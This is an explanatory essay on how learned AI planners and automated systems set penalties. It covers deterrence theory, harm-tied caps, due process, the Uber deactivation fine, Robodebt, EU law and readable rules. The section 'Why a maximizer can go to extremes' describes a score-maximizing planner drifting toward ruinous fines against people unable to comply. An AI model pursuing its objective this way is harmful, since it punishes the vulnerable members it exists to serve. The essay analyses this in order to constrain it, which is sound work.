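A fine of 1,000 imposed on one offender in a hundred deters a risk-neutral person as well as a fine of 10 imposed on every offender, and it needs far fewer inspectors. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. He suggests that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so severely while catching so few criminals. In Polinsky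 and Shavell's version, the only limit on the fine is the offender's total wealth.

The formula conflicts with ordinal proportionality even when fines are moderate. Suppose two farmers each take water worth 10 to their neighbours, one beside the road, where a patrol catches half of those who do so, and the other from a remote field, where it catches only a tenth. The formula sets their fines at 20 and 100, although they did the same harm.

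Economists also argue against extreme fines. Most people dislike risk, so a small chance of a ruinous fine is worse for them than a certain fine of the same average amount. If taking 1 unit of water and taking 50 both carry a ruinous fine, the fine gives a farmer who is going to steal anyway no reason to take 1 instead of 50. Becker adds that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe.

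### Why a maximizer can go to extremes

A planner can come to set huge fines even if nobody programmed it with Becker's theory. In this example, the planner's score falls with every violation but is unaffected by fines, because the money goes to other members. The harm is again 10, and the planner detects one violation in ten. A hundred members would each gain between 0 and 20 from breaking the rule, with gains evenly spread across that range. Five others break it whatever the fine, perhaps because they are ill.

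| Fine | Members who break the rule each round | Average total of fines each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 0 |
| 100 | 55 | 550 |
| 200 | 5 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1,000 |

Raising the fine to 200 improves the score, but raising it further doesn't change the score. Training therefore doesn't favour 200 over 2,000, so the fine can drift upwards and harm the five people who can't comply. A few virtual players with unusually strong temptations would push it up.

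If the score also falls slightly with every coin of fines imposed, a fine of 2,000 becomes worse than one of 200. But 200 is still better than 100, because it deters so many people that the planner seldom has to impose it. A deduction like this discourages a planner from carrying out penalties, but does little to discourage it from threatening severe ones that almost everyone avoids by obeying.

The best penalty also depends on whether the cost of imposing it is fixed or grows with severity. Polinsky and Shavell show that if each fine costs the authorities a fixed amount to impose, the best fine rises by that amount, because the offender should cover that cost too. Costs that grow with severity can lower the best penalty. Becker finds that the more a unit of punishment costs society, the milder the punishment should be and the more offenders society should catch.

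The two Koster planners fit this pattern. The 2022 planner lost little more than a player's vote by withholding that player's coins, and it withheld almost everything. In the pool game, each exclusion directly lowered what players kept that round, and exclusions were usually brief. But the games also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of what the planner lost by punishing.

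### Building limits into training

Developers can limit severity with a hard cap tied to harm, a rule that contributing more never lowers a person's payout, and a cost on every sanction. Together they turn training into a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \lambda \sum_i s_i\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le s_i \le \kappa h_i \;\text{ and }\; \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial c_i} \ge 0 \;\text{ for every person } i$$

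θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and *R* for the planner's original score. For each person, *s* is the sanction, *h* the harm they caused, *c* their contribution and *y* their payout. Under the last condition, a person's payout can't fall when they contribute more and everyone else's contributions stay the same. People have to choose λ, which sets how heavily each unit of sanction counts against the planner's score, and κ, the largest multiple of the harm that a sanction may reach.

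Software can enforce the cap by trimming any penalty that exceeds it. It should do this during training as well as afterwards, so the planner learns what works within the limit. The designers also have to define an unsanctioned payout. If they use equal division and set κ to 1, the player who gave 4 coins can lose at most 7.2 of their 13.6-coin share. That player gets at least 6.4 coins from the fund and finishes with at least 12.4, more than the 10 they could guarantee by giving nothing. In this case, the cap also removes the incentive to give nothing instead of a little.

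The rule that contributing more must not lower a player's payout has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version counts only coins from the fund. The 2022 threshold roughly passes it, since players get about nothing whether they give 0 or 4. The stronger version also counts the coins a player kept, and the threshold fails it because someone who gives 4 finishes with less than someone who gives none. To pass, each extra coin contributed must bring back at least one coin. With a multiplier of 1.6, that reserves 1 coin of every 1.6 for the contributor and leaves 0.6 to share. Contributing then never leaves a player with fewer coins, so the dilemma disappears, but the planner has less to give to poorer players. Equal division also fails the stronger version, since it returns only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed. Developers can guarantee the weaker version by designing the network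 so that a player's share never falls when they contribute more.

Lowering the system's training score for every sanction is easier than adding a cap but, like any soft constraint, doesn't guarantee that penalties stay within a limit. It works best alongside a cap, where it can discourage unnecessary penalties that the cap allows.

### A capped fine, worked through

To see what a cap costs, suppose that a group chooses both the fine and how often to check. The harm is 10, people's gains from breaking the rule run evenly from 0 to 20, and each check costs 3. The cap is three times the harm. The group wants to minimize its average loss per opportunity to break the rule:

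$$\min_{p,\,f}\; L = \frac{(10 - pf)^2}{40} + 3p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f \le 30$$

The fraction is the loss from people who break the rule although they gain less than they harm others, and 3*p* is the cost of checking. A higher fine achieves the same deterrence with fewer checks, so the best fine is the full 30. Putting in *f* = 30 and setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

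$$-1.5\,(10 - 30p) + 3 = 0$$

The solution is *p* = 0.267, so the group checks about 27 percent of the time and the expected fine is 8. The table compares this group with one that can fine people up to 300, everything they have.

| | Cap of 30 | Fines up to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine | 30 | 300 |
| How often the group checks | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Expected fine | 8 | 9.8 |
| Loss from harmful violations | 0.100 | 0.001 |
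| Cost of checking | 0.800 | 0.098 |
| Total loss | 0.900 | 0.099 |

Without enforcement, the loss would be 2.5. The cap raises the group's loss by about 0.8 per opportunity but preserves two thirds of the benefit of enforcement. Most of that increase comes from checks, so it shrinks as checking takes fewer resources. Becker similarly argues that better police technology reduces the need for severe punishment.

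Many planners observe everything. Both Koster planners, for example, saw every contribution, so the chance of detection was 1 and, under Becker's formula, the fine would be no larger than the harm. A designer of such a system can't justify a larger fine by saying that most offenders go undetected.

### People who cannot bear the loss

A cap tied to harm can still ruin someone. A fine of 30 coins is minor for a person with 1,000 but takes everything from a person with 30. Deterrence theory offers little protection, because it treats wealth only as a limit on how much can be collected. Polinsky and Shavell find that if officials can't tell who is poor, it may even be worth threatening to imprison anyone who doesn't pay. The threat makes richer offenders pay, but it also sends people who can't pay to prison.

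Von Hirsch suggests measuring severity by how a penalty typically affects a person's quality of life. Finland, Germany and other countries take a similar approach with day fines. The court sets a number of days according to how serious the offence is, then multiplies it by an amount based on the offender's income. Von Hirsch also thinks severely deprived offenders may be less culpable, because they face greater obstacles to obeying the law, but he warns that lighter sentences for them would create practical and political difficulties.

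Penalties do the most damage when they make it harder to comply next time. Under the proportional rule in the pool game, a player's next offer is 1.4 times what they last returned, as long as the pool isn't full. Suppose four players start with 50 units each and keep only what they need to live on, which is 20 a round for one player and 14 for each of the others. The player who needs 20 returns 30 and next receives 42, then 30.8, then 15.1. That is less than the player needs, so they return nothing and never get another offer. The other three can return 36 and keep receiving about 50.

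Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. They compare it to cuts in unemployment benefits, which may contribute to long-term ill health and so keep people out of work. A floor can prevent the trap. If *w* is what a person has and *m* is the minimum they need to live and to comply next time, the cap becomes

$$s_i \le \min\big(\kappa h_i,\; \max(0,\; w_i - m_i)\big)$$

Somebody below the minimum would then lose nothing, but the group could still ask for something they are able to give, such as an afternoon's work on the canal.

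### Starting with a small penalty

Even a penalty within the cap may be too severe for a first violation. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified *graduated sanctions* as a feature that long-lasting systems tended to share. People who broke a rule usually faced a mild penalty at first, and heavier ones for repeated or serious violations. Other users, or officials who answered to them, imposed the penalties. These communities also tended to have good monitoring and a say in their own rules, so we can't tell from her cases how much graduated sanctions achieved by themselves.

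Starting small makes sense because a first violation may be a mistake or the result of an emergency. A token fine shows that somebody noticed, and it costs the person little if they had a good excuse. Von Hirsch also favours a modest discount for first offenders, to allow for human weakness. The discount shrinks with each repetition until the person receives the full penalty the offence deserves, and the penalty then stops rising. If each violation does 10 coins of harm and the cap equals the harm, fines of 2, 5, 10 and 10 would stay within this limit, but fines of 2, 20 and 200 would not.

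A planner can penalize a first lapse more lightly than later ones only if it has information about people's past behavior. The 2022 planner had no memory, so it could not do this. The pool planner had a memory, but nothing in its training required it to penalize first lapses lightly.

### Does proportionality sacrifice welfare?

In the worked example, about half the people gain more than the expected fine of 9.8 by breaking the rule, so they break it, and roughly one in thirty of them pays the 300 and loses everything. Ruin is therefore not as rare as someone who cares only about total welfare might claim. They might also call the 0.8 coins a waste, but the calculation favours the higher fine partly because it treats a fine as a harmless transfer between risk-neutral people. If people dread ruin, the higher fine may not improve welfare at all.

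Von Hirsch also doubts that abandoning proportionality gains much in practice. He argues that crime rates respond little to small changes in severity, so modest departures achieve little, while large ones might work but are the most unfair. A proportionate scale also deters people, so anyone who wants to depart from it must show an additional benefit.

Polinsky and Shavell try to count fairness as part of welfare by including people's dislike of sanctions that don't match the gravity of an act. Suppose the right expected fine for double parking is $10. Officials could fine one offender in a thousand $10,000, but if people think any fine above $100 is unfair, it may be better to catch one in ten and fine them $100. But the limit then depends on what most people happen to mind, so minorities still need the cap as a hard constraint.

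The welfare objection is most serious when a violation is very harmful and almost impossible to detect, such as poisoning a shared well at night. A cap tied to harm allows a heavy penalty there, but perhaps not one heavy enough to make up for the low chance of catching anyone. The group would then have to accept some extra risk or reduce it another way, such as by locking the well.

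## Notice, hearing and appeal for automated sanctions

A penalty can be within any reasonable cap and still fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If Brook's logbook shows 9 hours of canal cleaning for a member who did 11, that member loses a month's water under a rule that everybody read and accepted. *Due process* is the legal term for the procedures that should prevent such mistakes and give people a chance to argue their case. The details differ between legal systems, but seven requirements are common.

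| Requirement | In Brook | How automation can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule published beforehand | Members know how many hours they must do | The rule exists only inside a network |
| Notice of the charge | A letter gives the month and the recorded hours | The account simply stops working |
| Access to the evidence | The member can read the logbook | The company treats its scores as trade secrets |
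| A hearing | A neighbour can confirm the missing hours | A web form accepts only preset answers |
| An impartial decider | Nobody who would get the withheld water decides the case | The company that keeps the money also hears the complaint |
| Reasons | The decision explains why the logbook outweighed the neighbour | The message mentions only a "violation of our terms" |
| Appeal | Someone else can reverse the decision | The same program runs again on the same data |

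The requirements depend on each other. A member who doesn't know about the threshold has no reason to think two missing hours matter, and so may never ask to see the logbook.

### How much procedure is enough

A full hearing for every parking ticket would cost far more than the tickets bring in. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure a government owes people before it takes something from them. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when officials concluded, mainly from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. They sent him their reasons, he disputed them in writing, and they stopped the payments. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the hearing should have come first. The court considered three factors:

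1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely a mistake is under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost

The court ruled against Eldridge, although six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. It thought disability benefits were different because people didn't have to be poor to receive them, and because written medical reports left less to settle in a hearing. Justice William Brennan disagreed, pointing out that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges lost their home and furniture, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

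People often read the test as a comparison of costs and benefits. If *e*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of a wrongful penalty now, *e*<sub>1</sub> the chance with the safeguard, *L* the loss to the person and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case, the safeguard is worth having when

$$(e_0 - e_1)\,L > C$$

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that this formula leaves out dignity. People may reasonably want to be heard before they lose something important, even if a hearing is unlikely to change the result. The formula is therefore better at showing that a safeguard is justified than at showing that it is unnecessary.

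The American test applies to governments and not to private platforms, but any operator of automated penalties can use it.

### When most of the accused are innocent

The second factor, the risk of a mistake, is easy to misjudge. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts and 1 percent of their owners cheat. Its software catches 95 percent of the cheaters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else.

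| | Cheats | Honest users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| All accounts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 98 percent of the accounts, yet 198 of the 293 people it flags are innocent. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that someone it flags is a cheat:

$$P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.32$$

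If 20 percent of users cheated, the same software would flag 1,900 cheats and 160 honest users, so only 8 percent of those flagged would be innocent. To estimate how many penalties will be wrongful, an operator therefore needs to know how common cheating is among the people the software checks, as well as the vendor's accuracy figures.

Suppose a suspension costs a driver €1,000 and a person can review each case beforehand for €20. Reviewing all 293 cases costs €5,860. If the reviewers recognize 80 percent of the innocent drivers, they save 158 people a total of €158,000, so the review is well worth the cost even if they let a few cheats go.

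An appeal after the suspension protects fewer people. If half of the innocent drivers appeal and 80 percent of those succeed, 79 get their accounts back and 119 don't. The 79 still lose income while they are suspended. Suspending first makes sense when waiting would be dangerous, such as after a credible report that a driver assaulted a passenger, but a suspension for alleged fare padding can usually wait a few days.

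New evidence helps more than a second look at the old evidence. A second check with the same error rates as the first, but unrelated mistakes, would again flag about 90 of the 95 cheats and only 4 of the 198 innocent users. Rerunning the same software on the same data would flag all 198 again.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software automatically blocked some European drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block. Low ratings could too and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, could lead to a permanent block if they persisted. Blocked drivers could not earn anything through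 Uber.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the European Union.

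In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a third fine on Uber arising from the complaint, of €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22, and had not told them enough about this, contrary to Article 13. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 percent.

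Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision. The company disputes some of the facts, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the regulator has not published a total. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said it had abandoned the policies years ago and now offers human review and appeals.

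The dispute concerns the automated application of a rule, not a rule that a planner discovered by maximizing a score. The GDPR doesn't prohibit companies from rating drivers or closing their accounts, and neither ground for the fine was that the drivers were punished too harshly. The same software could lawfully have produced the same list of suspects if a person had properly considered each case before blocking the account.

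A review could have changed the outcome of the fraud cases. A detour looks the same in the location data whether the driver wanted a higher fare or the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy, so the easiest way to find out which happened is to ask the driver.

The fine doesn't compensate the drivers. According to Sterling, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

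### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, yet it harmed far more people. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records, to find people who might have understated their income. If it did not know when someone had earned the money, it spread the annual total evenly over 26 two-week periods.

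Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, reporting no income. Their annual income was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, so the scheme wrongly treated them as owing money.

Officials wrote to people about the discrepancy, sometimes years after they had done the work. Anyone who didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips could be billed for a debt based on the average. People therefore had to disprove debts the government had never properly established. Repaying a real debt isn't a penalty, but many of these debts weren't real, and some people also had to pay a 10 percent recovery fee.

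The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In November 2019, in a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, it conceded that an average alone could not establish her debt. It later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

By 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare cases were rejecting debts based on averages. The government did not challenge those decisions in a higher court but kept using the method on everyone else, so winning an appeal cancelled only that person's debt.

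### What EU law requires in December 2026

Four EU laws cover different parts of the problem.

| Law | What it gives people | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decision before a platform suspends or closes a worker's account, written reasons, and a review within two weeks of a request | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December, and most countries missed it |
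| Digital Services Act | Reasons when an online platform restricts a user's content or account, a free complaint procedure, and access to outside dispute settlement | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision | In force on paper since August 2026, but the high-risk rules it relies on don't apply yet |

Article 22 makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

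Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated people's scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the score and the penalty.

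*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula doesn't meet that standard, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may, so Brook could tell a member, "One more hour of cleaning would have saved your water." A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

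These protections could change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could then automate a decision even if a person could have made the same one. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

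The Platform Work Directive deals most directly with cases like Uber's, but member states must pass laws to implement it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and found on 1 December that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, counted four countries. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In the other countries, drivers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but they can still rely on the GDPR.

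The Digital Services Act is more useful to someone who sells or posts online. Its duty to give reasons applies when a platform restricts people because of content that is illegal or breaks its terms, so it doesn't fit a driver restricted for low ratings. The Court of Justice also held in 2017 that Uber's UberPop was a transport service rather than a purely online one, so the act may not cover such services at all.

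Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, including systems that employers use to evaluate or dismiss workers. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

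In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk, which will now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives delays in writing technical standards as one reason. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, leaves Article 86 unchanged. People therefore seem to have a right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems before any system on the list legally counts as high-risk. A court may have to decide whether they can use that right before December 2027.

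### Does human review correct anything?

Several of these protections rely on a human reviewer, who may do little more than approve what the software recommends. Reviewing the 293 flagged accounts takes about two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, or 73 hours at 15 minutes each. If an employer allows only one afternoon for the review, the reviewer won't have time to call the drivers.

The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when they should. PPC Land also cites a survey by the authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention. A right to request review may not protect those people, but review that happens without a request does.

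Evidence on whether reviewers correct errors is mixed. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, clerks changed the assigned category in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But three experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, published in 2023, found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Reviewers may approve so many decisions more because of heavy workloads and poor information than because they place special trust in computers.

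A low rate of reversals is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. It would be fine in Poland if the software had sorted nearly everyone correctly, but alarming on the platform in the earlier example, where two thirds of the people flagged are innocent. Even a high rate proves little, as a comparison of three imaginary reviewers shows.

| Reviewer | Innocent people cleared (of 198) | Cheats cleared (of 95) | Flags overturned |
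|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | about 99 | about 48 | 50% |
| Investigates carefully | 158 | 10 | 57% |

A reviewer who tosses a coin and one who checks each case carefully can overturn similar numbers of flags. To tell them apart, an operator needs cases where it already knows whether the flag was wrong. It can secretly add such cases to the reviewers' work and measure how often they clear innocent people and how often they clear cheats. If the two rates are about the same, the review isn't separating the guilty from the innocent.

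The operator can also have two groups of reviewers decide the same cases, showing the software's recommendation to only one group. If that group makes more mistakes when the recommendation is wrong, reviewers should form their own view before seeing it. Reviewers also need evidence beyond the score, and they shouldn't have to justify a reversal at length if they can approve a penalty with one click. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this problem by protecting staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding an automated decision.

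### Facts, rules and objectives

People may contest the facts of their case, the rule that attaches a penalty to those facts, or the objective the rule serves. Even an excellent reviewer can resolve only some of these complaints.

| What the person contests | A complaint in Brook | A complaint from a driver | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I did 11 hours, not 9." | "The detour avoided a closed road." | A reviewer |
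| The rule | "Half the hours is too many for someone who is ill." | "A few bad ratings shouldn't close an account." | Whoever enacted the rule |
| The objective | "The optimizer maximized the total water supply and ignored whether every household had enough." | "The company cares about ratings and not about whether they are fair." | Whoever chose what the system maximizes |

Secrecy can make it impossible to dispute even the facts behind a sanction. The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company's software as a reason to dismiss teachers. The company kept its methods secret, so teachers could not check whether it had calculated their scores correctly. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The district had acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score would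 mean running the whole analysis again, which could change other teachers' scores.

A planner that divides a fixed amount has the same difficulty. Suppose four households share 7,000 litres of water in proportion to their hours of work. The logbook shows 20 hours each for three households and 10 for the fourth, so the three get 2,000 litres each and the fourth gets 1,000. If the fourth household proves that it also worked 20 hours, each household should have received 1,750 litres. The other three would each have to return 250 litres that they may already have used. A group can avoid this by keeping a small reserve for successful appeals.

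People who contest the rule need a way to reach those who can change it, which the Robodebt appeals did not provide. A group could require its appeals body to report when appeals repeatedly succeed on the same ground, and suspend the rule until the members have reconsidered it. Under Robodebt, that would have helped people who never appealed. If nobody can say what the rule is, as in Crane, even a successful appeal may not reveal who else the same mistake has harmed.

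Corrections to a learned rule may not last. Suppose Brook's members add an exception for illness. If they later retrain the optimizer on the same objective, the new proposed rule may omit the exception, because excusing people reduces the amount of work done. To keep the exception, the members would have to make it a fixed constraint or change the objective.

A system's objective is the hardest thing for one person to contest. One farmer's lost crop isn't enough to show that maximizing total water was a mistake, since any rule will disappoint somebody. The evidence usually has to come from many cases, such as a pattern of the smallest farms losing water most often. Individual rights to contest a decision are poorly suited to this, but the Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. Representatives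 can compare many workers' experiences and argue about what the system should achieve.

### Retraining as a change of law

Suppose Brook does let its network apply the rule directly, and an engineer retrains it over the winter with new data. In the autumn, members kept their water if they did half of their assigned hours, but in the spring they need to do 55 percent. No member voted for the change, and someone who does 10 hours out of 20, as they always have, loses a month's water.

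If a council had raised the threshold, it would have had to publish the new rule before enforcing it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system of rules fails as law if the rules are secret or retroactive, or change so often that people can't adjust to them. Retraining can cause all three problems without anybody intending it. An operator should therefore treat retraining that changes who gets penalized, or how severely, as a change of law.

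This means giving each version of the network a number and a starting date, announcing changes beforehand, and applying a new version only to later conduct. The operator must also keep old versions, because someone who appeals in April about a penalty from October is entitled to a decision under the rule in force in October. European human rights law makes an exception in criminal cases, where defendants benefit if the law becomes milder before their final judgment. A group could adopt the same principle for learned sanctions.

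A change that improves detection without changing the rule needs less notice. If police buy a more accurate speed camera, they don't have to announce a new speed limit, because the same driving is still illegal. A platform can likewise improve its fraud-detection software without changing what counts as fraud, although people should still be able to challenge the new evidence. But a planner that goes straight from data to penalties may not separate detection from the rule. If it starts penalizing someone after retraining, it may be unclear whether it has become better at detecting violations or has started treating new conduct as a violation.

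A network can also treat people differently without retraining. The pool planner followed one fixed policy, which was harsher when the pool was low. Players needed advance notice that the size of the pool affected how harshly they were treated, but not a new notice each time it fell.

An operator can check whether retraining has changed the rule by running the old and new versions on the same past records and comparing whom each penalizes. The total number of penalties isn't a reliable guide. If each version penalizes 200 of 10,000 people but only 140 people are on both lists, the penalty rate is unchanged, yet the new version penalizes 60 people whom the old one did not. Someone should review those 60 cases before the new version takes effect.

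EU law already requires notice of some changes. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform workers before changing automated systems in ways that affect working conditions, and the Digital Services Act requires online services to tell users about significant changes to their terms. The AI Act gives operators a reason to describe changes as minor, because a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules start to apply is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change. The engineer in Brook could move the threshold from 50 to 55 percent without changing any code.

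Frequent retraining is a problem because hardly anyone will read a new notice every week. Operators could introduce changes together once or twice a year, except for urgent corrections that only make penalties milder. They also need to describe each change in terms people can act on. For example, members of Brook need to know that from March 10 hours of cleaning will no longer be enough and they will have to do 11, not just that the model has been updated.

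## Turning a learned policy into rules people can read

Brook's operator can announce that members now need 11 hours of cleaning only if somebody knows that the network requires this. A trained network's decisions come from thousands of numbers rather than written rules, so somebody has to find a simpler rule that behaves in much the same way. Researchers call this *distillation*. The rule's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the network's decisions.

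### A one-line rule for the shared pool

The clearest success comes from the common-pool game. Koster and colleagues had noticed that their planner shared more equally when the pool was fuller, so they wrote a rule with the same property. Player *i*'s offer in round *t* is

$$e_{i,t} = w_t\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w_t)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}, \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{R_t}{200}\right)^{22}$$

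where *R* is the size of the pool, 200 is its maximum and *c* is what a player returned in the previous round. This is the same mixture of equal and proportional shares as in the simple rules that had done badly, except that the weight *w* now changes with the pool.

| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Weight on past returns |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 0% |
| 190 | 32% | 68% |
| 180 | 10% | 90% |
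| 160 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

If the pool holds 190 units, a player who made 40 percent of the last round's returns gets about 67. Equal division would give that player 47.5 units and proportional division would give 76.

The researchers chose the exponent by testing 101 values between almost 0 and about 148 on virtual players and keeping the one that produced the highest total earnings. An exponent near 0 gives nearly equal shares however full the pool is, while a very high one gives proportional shares until the pool is completely full. The best value was high because sharing more equally from a small pool gave readmitted players too little to take part properly.

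The researchers based the rule's form on their observations and chose its exponent using simulated earnings. They did not fit it to the planner's individual decisions, so it imitates the planner's general approach. The rule uses only the previous round and always distributes the whole pool, whereas the planner had a longer memory and could hold units back. The longer memory may not have mattered much, since Koster and colleagues also trained a planner without one and found it only slightly less effective.

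### How the rule did with people

Two more experiments compared the rule with a planner. For the second, the researchers trained new virtual players on 990 games and then trained a new planner on those players.

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Original | Retrained |
| Games under each | 40 | 80 |
| Total earnings | No reliable difference | Higher under the planner |
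| Inequality | Lower under the rule | Lower under the rule |

Forty games are too few to establish that the rule and the original planner were equally good. The retrained planner's lead in earnings in the second comparison was modest, though. The test statistics imply that in a randomly chosen pair of games, one under the retrained planner and one under the rule, the planner's game would have higher earnings about 61 percent of the time, and the rule's game would be more equal about 76 percent of the time.

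Players also rated the system they had played under on eight statements, such as whether it was fair, whether it was easy to understand and whether they would like to play with it again. The readable rule got clearly better ratings. But the ratings came from two separate groups, and no player had tried both systems and compared them directly.

A more serious problem is that the two groups received different explanations. Players under the rule were told that everyone would tend to get something when the pool was large, and that those who had returned the most would get more when it was small. Players under the planner were told only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. The explanation alone could have made the rule seem clearer and fairer, and it could also have changed how people played, which would affect the comparison of earnings and inequality.

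Researchers could separate these effects by running the readable rule with only the vague explanation. They can't easily run the planner with an accurate explanation, because nobody knows how to write one. The ratings therefore don't show that people prefer the rule's decisions, but being able to explain a rule is an advantage in itself.

Even the rule's explanation was imprecise. Equal sharing has a weight of less than 1 percent when there are 160 units in a pool of 200, but a player might reasonably think 160 was a lot and expect fairly equal offers. People who vote on a readable formula still need an accurate description of what it does at different values.

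In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, half under the retrained planner and half under the proportional rule with a fuller explanation. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. The experiment did not include the readable mixture, so it does not show whether the mixture's disadvantage would grow or disappear as people gain experience.

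### Drawing a policy

Because the 2022 planner had no memory, Koster and colleagues could draw its policy as a coloured surface, which they called a "beach plot". One axis shows what fraction of their own coins the richest player contributed, the other shows the same for the other three players combined, and the colour shows the richest player's share of the fund. They drew human referees' decisions the same way, so anyone can compare the two by eye.

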